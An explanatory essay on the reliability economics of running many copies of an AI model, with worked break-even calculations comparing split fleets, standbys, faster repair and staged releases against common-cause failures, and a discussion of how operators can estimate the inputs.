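A split fleet gives up some output every month and helps only in the rare month when a shared failure strikes. It is therefore worthwhile only if losing every copy does much more harm than the resulting loss of output. In the illustrative example below, the extra harm must be equivalent to more than seven months of full output to justify a good slow variant, and almost three years to justify a poor one. A standby or a staged release often gives useful protection while giving up much less output.

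### Why extra copies stop helping

Engineers who design safety systems have long had to allow for a single cause that disables several backups. Many of them use the *beta-factor model*, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, call it perhaps the most commonly used approach across industries. It divides a component's failure rate λ into two parts:

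λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ.

Here β is the share of failures that come from a common cause, and the rest affect one component alone. The model assumes that a common cause stops every component at once. This is the instant-death case, in which larger populations were no safer.

For a fleet, let p be the chance that a shared fault stops all copies in a given month, and let q be the chance that a copy fails on its own. With n copies, the chance of total loss is

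p + (1 − p)qⁿ.

Suppose p = 0.02 and q = 0.05. The chance of total loss is 6.9 per cent with one copy, 2.25 per cent with two, and 2.01 per cent with three. With a thousand copies it is still 2 per cent, because adding copies shrinks only the second term.

In this example, shared faults cause 29 per cent of a copy's failures (0.02/0.069). Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, give typical β values of 1 to 10 per cent for well-designed backup equipment, and larger values if the components share their environment, design or maintenance. Copies of one AI model usually share all three. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) applies the same failure model to AI systems that check one another's work. It derives a β of about 46 per cent from nine language-model judges that were together worth about two independent votes.

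It is reasonable to assume that everything fails at once when the cause is a flaw in shared weights, but not for every common cause. Lagos and Ávila set six models of common-cause failure to the same β for any pair of components. In systems of 30 components with β = 20 per cent, the average number that failed together at the first failure ranged from 1.2 to 6, depending on the model. An operator therefore cannot use a β measured on pairs of copies to predict how much of a large fleet will fail together.

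### How costly must a total loss be?

If the fleet also includes a slow variant that can fail only when the fast one does, and then fails with probability c, the monthly chance of total loss falls from p to pc, ignoring failures of single copies. With p = 0.02, that chance is 0.002 for a good slow variant (c = 0.1) and 0.016 for a poor one (c = 0.8). Over a year, the chance of at least one total loss is 22 per cent for the all-fast fleet, 2.4 per cent with the good slow variant and 18 per cent with the poor one.

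As an illustration, suppose the slow variant takes 20 per cent of the fleet's capacity and works at 30 per cent of the fast variant's speed. Suppose also that a shared failure lasts a month. One unit of output is what an all-fast fleet produces in a month at full output.

The all-fast fleet has an average output of 0.98 a month. With c = 0.1, the split fleet averages

0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.998 = 0.784 + 0.060 = 0.844.

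The split therefore reduces output by 0.136 a month, and it lowers the chance of total loss by 0.02 − 0.002 = 0.018. It breaks even if a total loss costs

0.136 / 0.018 = 7.6 months

of full output, on top of the output lost during the failure. With c = 0.8, the output is almost the same, at 0.843, but the chance of total loss falls by only 0.004. The break-even cost is then 0.137/0.004, or about 34 months.

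A shared failure happens once every 50 months on average, and splitting the fleet reduces output over that time by 6.8 months' worth. If c = 0.1, the slow variant survives nine in ten of these failures, so the split gives up 7.6 months of output for each total loss it prevents.

#### Changing the share and the speed

If s is the slow share of capacity and v is the slow variant's relative speed, the break-even cost is

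s × [(1 − v)(1 − p) / (p(1 − c)) − v].

| Slow share of capacity | Relative speed | Break-even cost, c = 0.1 | Break-even cost, c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 15.1 months | 68.5 months |
| 20% | 30% | 7.6 months | 34.2 months |
| 5% | 30% | 1.9 months | 8.6 months |
| 20% | 80% | 2.0 months | 9.6 months |
| 5% | 80% | 0.5 months | 2.4 months |

The formula favours a very small slow share because it counts the fleet as saved if any of the slow variant keeps working. In practice, the operator needs enough output to do the critical work. If that work takes 6 per cent of normal output, a variant at 30 per cent speed needs 20 per cent of the capacity. One at 80 per cent speed needs only 7.5 per cent, which lowers the break-even cost from 7.6 months to 0.8.

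A split makes much less sense if every lost unit of output does equal harm. The slow copies in the original example keep 6 per cent of normal output going, so they prevent only 6 per cent of the harm. A failure with no surviving output would then have to do 126 months' worth of damage to justify them, whatever their share. A split therefore makes the most sense for a service where a few surviving copies can prevent most of the damage, for example by handling emergencies.

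Small fleets face two further difficulties. An operator with ten copies can't make 1 per cent of them slow, and needs at least two slow copies if one might break down by itself. The operator also has to test and update the second variant, whatever the size of the fleet. Suppose this upkeep uses half of one copy's output. In a fleet of ten, that is 5 per cent of total output and adds 2.8 months to the break-even cost, compared with less than a day in a fleet of a thousand.

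#### Short outages

The month-long failure in the example is much longer than an ordinary outage. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a register of AI service disruptions from January 2025 to October 2026. Anthropic had 303 disruptions that affected developers and lasted between an hour and a day, or about 14 a month. They lasted 2.8 hours on average.

Suppose each of these stopped every fast copy, which probably exaggerates their reach. With 20 per cent of capacity in a slow variant at 30 per cent speed and c = 0.1, the split would break even if each total loss did harm equal to nearly eight hours of full output, on top of the 2.8 hours lost. That much extra harm is plausible for a hospital or a trading desk, but unlikely for an assistant whose users can come back later.

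### Cheaper ways to limit the damage

An operator should compare a split with other options as well as with doing nothing. The table uses p = 0.02, a slow variant with c = 0.1 that runs at 30 per cent speed, and other illustrative inputs explained below. It leaves out anything a standby produces during a failure.

| Arrangement | Chance of total loss per month | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| All fast | 2.00% | 0.98 |
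| Running split, 20% slow | 0.20% | 0.84 |
| Running split, 1% slow | 0.20% | 0.97 |
| Standby that starts nine times in ten | 0.38% | 0.98 |
| Staged release of updates | 1.64% | 0.98 |
| Repair in half the time | 2.00%, but half as long | 0.99 |

#### A standby

A standby reduces normal output only if the operator reserves hardware for it. After a failure, it can run on the hardware the fast copies leave idle. At 30 per cent speed, it would restore 30 per cent of normal output, whereas the 20 per cent slow share alone provides 6 per cent.

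A standby helps only if the switch to it works. Let h be the chance that the switch fails, because nobody notices the problem, the switching software breaks or the change takes too long. The probability that a running split prevents a total loss that the standby would not is then p(1 − c)h. Running the split is better than keeping a standby only if a total loss does more harm than losing 7.6/h months of output. That threshold is 76 months if the switch fails one time in ten, and about 15 months if it fails half the time. For a task where even a few seconds' interruption does the full damage, h is 1 and the standby is useless.

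*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) classified 156 serious incidents and recommends more automation and intelligent failover for quick recovery. But there is reason to expect a fairly high h. In *FailureAtlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) examined the gateways that route requests among several AI providers. In one stress test, a provider returned a brief error and 100 agents all retried at the same fixed intervals. The retries used up the provider's request limit each time, and a quarter of the requests failed permanently. They argue that such recovery mechanisms are most likely to fail when a provider is in trouble, which is when operators need them.

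Some failures also produce no alarm. In another of their tests, two processes overwrote each other's record of a conversation, so the model received an incomplete history while every request was marked as successful. A standby triggered by error messages would never have started. Their catalogue has only five entries, too few to show how often these failures happen.

The switch, the software that divides work between the two variants, can also be a new source of shared failure. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in systems that combine several models by majority vote. If the voting program fails with probability θ, adding models cannot bring the system's failure rate below θ. The same limit applies to the switch. If it has a 0.1 per cent chance of stopping the whole fleet in a month, it raises the chance of total loss in the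 good split from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent.

A large fleet can combine the two approaches by running the slow variant on 1 per cent of its capacity and expanding it after a failure. This reduces average output by only 0.007 a month. The small share also gives the operator regular evidence that the slow variant still works, and it keeps some service going if the expansion fails. Whether 1 per cent is enough depends on how much critical work there is.

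#### Faster repair

Faster repair reduces the damage from each shared failure, even if both variants fail, but it does not make failures less likely. Suppose a month-long total loss causes damage equal to 7.6 months of output, in addition to the month of lost output, and this damage builds up evenly. Halving the repair time prevents damage equal to 3.8 months of output and saves half a month of output, for a total of 4.3 months per failure. At one failure every 50 months, the operator could give up as much as 8.6 per cent of normal output for faster repair and still break even.

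Faster repair also weakens the case for the split. The split's break-even point barely changes, at 7.7 months, but a total loss now sets the operator back only 3.8 months. Faster repair is much less useful if most of the damage happens in the first minutes, or if the operator can't control the delay, as when a government order took Claude Fable 5 offline.

#### Staged release

Staged release, which CrowdStrike adopted after its faulty update, only helps with failures caused by updates. Changes to software or settings caused 20 per cent of the disruptions in Wu's register that have a stated cause. If the same share applied here and staged release caught nine in ten of those failures, p would fall from 2 to 1.64 per cent.

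This reduction of 0.36 percentage points is almost as large as the 0.4 points from the poor slow variant with c = 0.8, and that variant reduces output by 14 per cent. An operator should therefore normally stage updates before considering such a variant. The good slow variant prevents five times as many total losses as staging, so staging cannot replace it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends gradually increasing exposure in testing too, so that many faults appear in simulations before they can affect anyone. Neither kind of staging catches a fault that appears only at full scale or produces no visible error.

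### When one faulty variant is enough to do harm

A second variant can make things worse when the danger is that some copy does harm, as with data theft, rather than that every copy stops. If each of two variants has an independent 2 per cent chance of a harmful fault, the chance that at least one is faulty is 1 − 0.98², or 3.96 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for a single variant.

Adding a slow variant to a fast one can lower the risk of total loss and never raises it, because both variants must fail for everything to be lost. However, a fault in either variant is enough to cause harm, so the addition never lowers the risk of harm, and it raises that risk if the slow variant can be faulty when the fast one is not. The break-even calculation assumes that the slow variant is faulty only when the fast one is, so the risk of harm stays the same there.

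Each fault also reaches fewer copies in a split fleet. Whether this makes up for the extra chance of a fault depends on how harm grows with the number of faulty copies. The table shows the average harm for a fleet divided equally between the two variants, as a percentage of the harm from a fleet in which every copy is faulty.

| How harm depends on faulty copies | One variant | Two variants |
|---|---|---|
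| Any faulty copy does the full harm | 2.00% | 3.96% |
| Harm grows in proportion to their share | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| Harm grows with the square of their share | 2.00% | 1.02% |
| Harm occurs only if every copy is faulty | 2.00% | 0.04% |

A leaked password fits the first row, since one copy can reveal it as completely as a thousand. Small errors in separate customers' invoices fit the second row, and total loss fits the last. Stalled robotaxis may be closer to the third row, because a city can probably clear 50 blocked streets much more easily than 100.

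An operator can also use two variants to prevent harm by allowing an action only if both approve it. If their faults are independent, the probability that a harmful action gets through is at most 0.04 per cent. However, if a fault in either variant blocks all approvals, the system stops 3.96 per cent of the time. Both variants must also work on every task. The operator therefore has to choose whether the pair protects mainly against stopping or mainly against harmful actions, because improving one makes the other worse. Requiring agreement is usually better where stopping is safe, as with a red railway signal.

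### What the operator has to estimate

The monthly chance of a shared failure, p, is hard to measure because the event is rare. An operator who has run a fleet for 22 months without a shared failure can rule out only values of p above about 13 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out 2 per cent would take more than 12 years without a failure. The value of p matters a lot because halving it from 2 to 1 per cent doubles the break-even cost to about 15 months.

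Operators can learn faster by pooling their records. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, pools records on emergency diesel generators from several manufacturers. Wu's register is a first step for AI services, but its main count excludes disruptions of more than a day, which are the ones most like the failure in the example. The companies also gave no cause in about 95 per cent of their status reports.

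The simplest way to estimate the conditional failure probability, c, is to count incidents. If the fast variant has failed in 16 separate incidents and the slow one also failed in four of them, c is about 0.25. If the slow variant had failed in none of 30 such incidents, an operator could rule out a c above about 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, provided future failures are of the same kind.

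Operators can get more data by giving both variants the same difficult tasks and simulated faults. Tieman and Markou ran each model five times on every question and compared all 25 pairs of runs, so that chance differences between runs counted too. They measured how often both models were wrong when at least one was. Their measure differs from c, so if the fast variant fails 20 per cent of the time, the slow one 10 per cent and both together 6 per cent, their measure is 25 per cent (6/24) and c is 30 per cent (6/20).

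Repeated runs of one test do not count as separate incidents. Tunctürk and colleagues had three models read hazard warnings from official web pages for nine chemicals, ten times per chemical. When they counted each run separately, they estimated that the best model failed between 0.05 and 3.6 per cent of the time. When they counted each chemical once, the range widened to 0.4–34 per cent, and they could no longer tell whether the best model beat a majority vote of all three.

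The operator also has to look for shared parts. In 1998, the packing failed in both types of feedwater pump, motor-driven and turbine-driven, at the Sequoyah nuclear plant. In its handbook, the NRC advises against modelling such cases explicitly because there are too few data, but accepts that this may underestimate the risk. Two AI variants can similarly share a weakness if they use the same search tool or cloud provider. Problems at a cloud provider were the most common stated cause in Wu's register, at 27 per cent.

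When data are scarce, engineers use checklists. One from 1987, which Rausand and Lundteigen reproduce, scores features such as separation, similarity, procedures and training, and converts the total into a β between 0.001 and 0.3. An operator could list what two variants have in common, from training data to update schedules, but would need records of real AI failures to convert the score into a value for c. A precise estimate of c matters most when the slow variant is poor and c is high. Raising c from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the break-even cost from 7.6 to 8.5 months, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles it from 34 to 68.

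The **speed penalty** is the easiest quantity to measure because it shows up in normal operation. The operator can give both variants the same sample of real work on the same hardware and count the tasks each completes, taking into account the time people spend correcting errors and dealing with wrongly refused requests.

To estimate the harm from losing the whole fleet, the operator has to add up lasting effects, such as lost customers, penalties and injuries, and exclude work that people merely postpone. In Wu's study of automated trading on Ethereum, the number of accounts releasing new trading programs fell by about a third on the day of an eight-hour AI disruption. It seemed to rebound three days later, and the total over four days was about 15 per cent below normal. Programs already in use kept trading throughout. An operator who looked only at the first day would have overestimated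 the loss.

Past incidents and drills can show how long it takes to notice a fault, find its cause and restore service. If harm grows faster than the length of the outage, a few long failures can do most of the damage, so the average length is a poor guide. In Wu's register, OpenAI's disruptions lasted 5.1 hours on average and Anthropic's 2.8, but the one-day limit excludes the longest ones. An operator should also work out what would happen if a repair took weeks, particularly if it required retraining a model or getting permission from a government.
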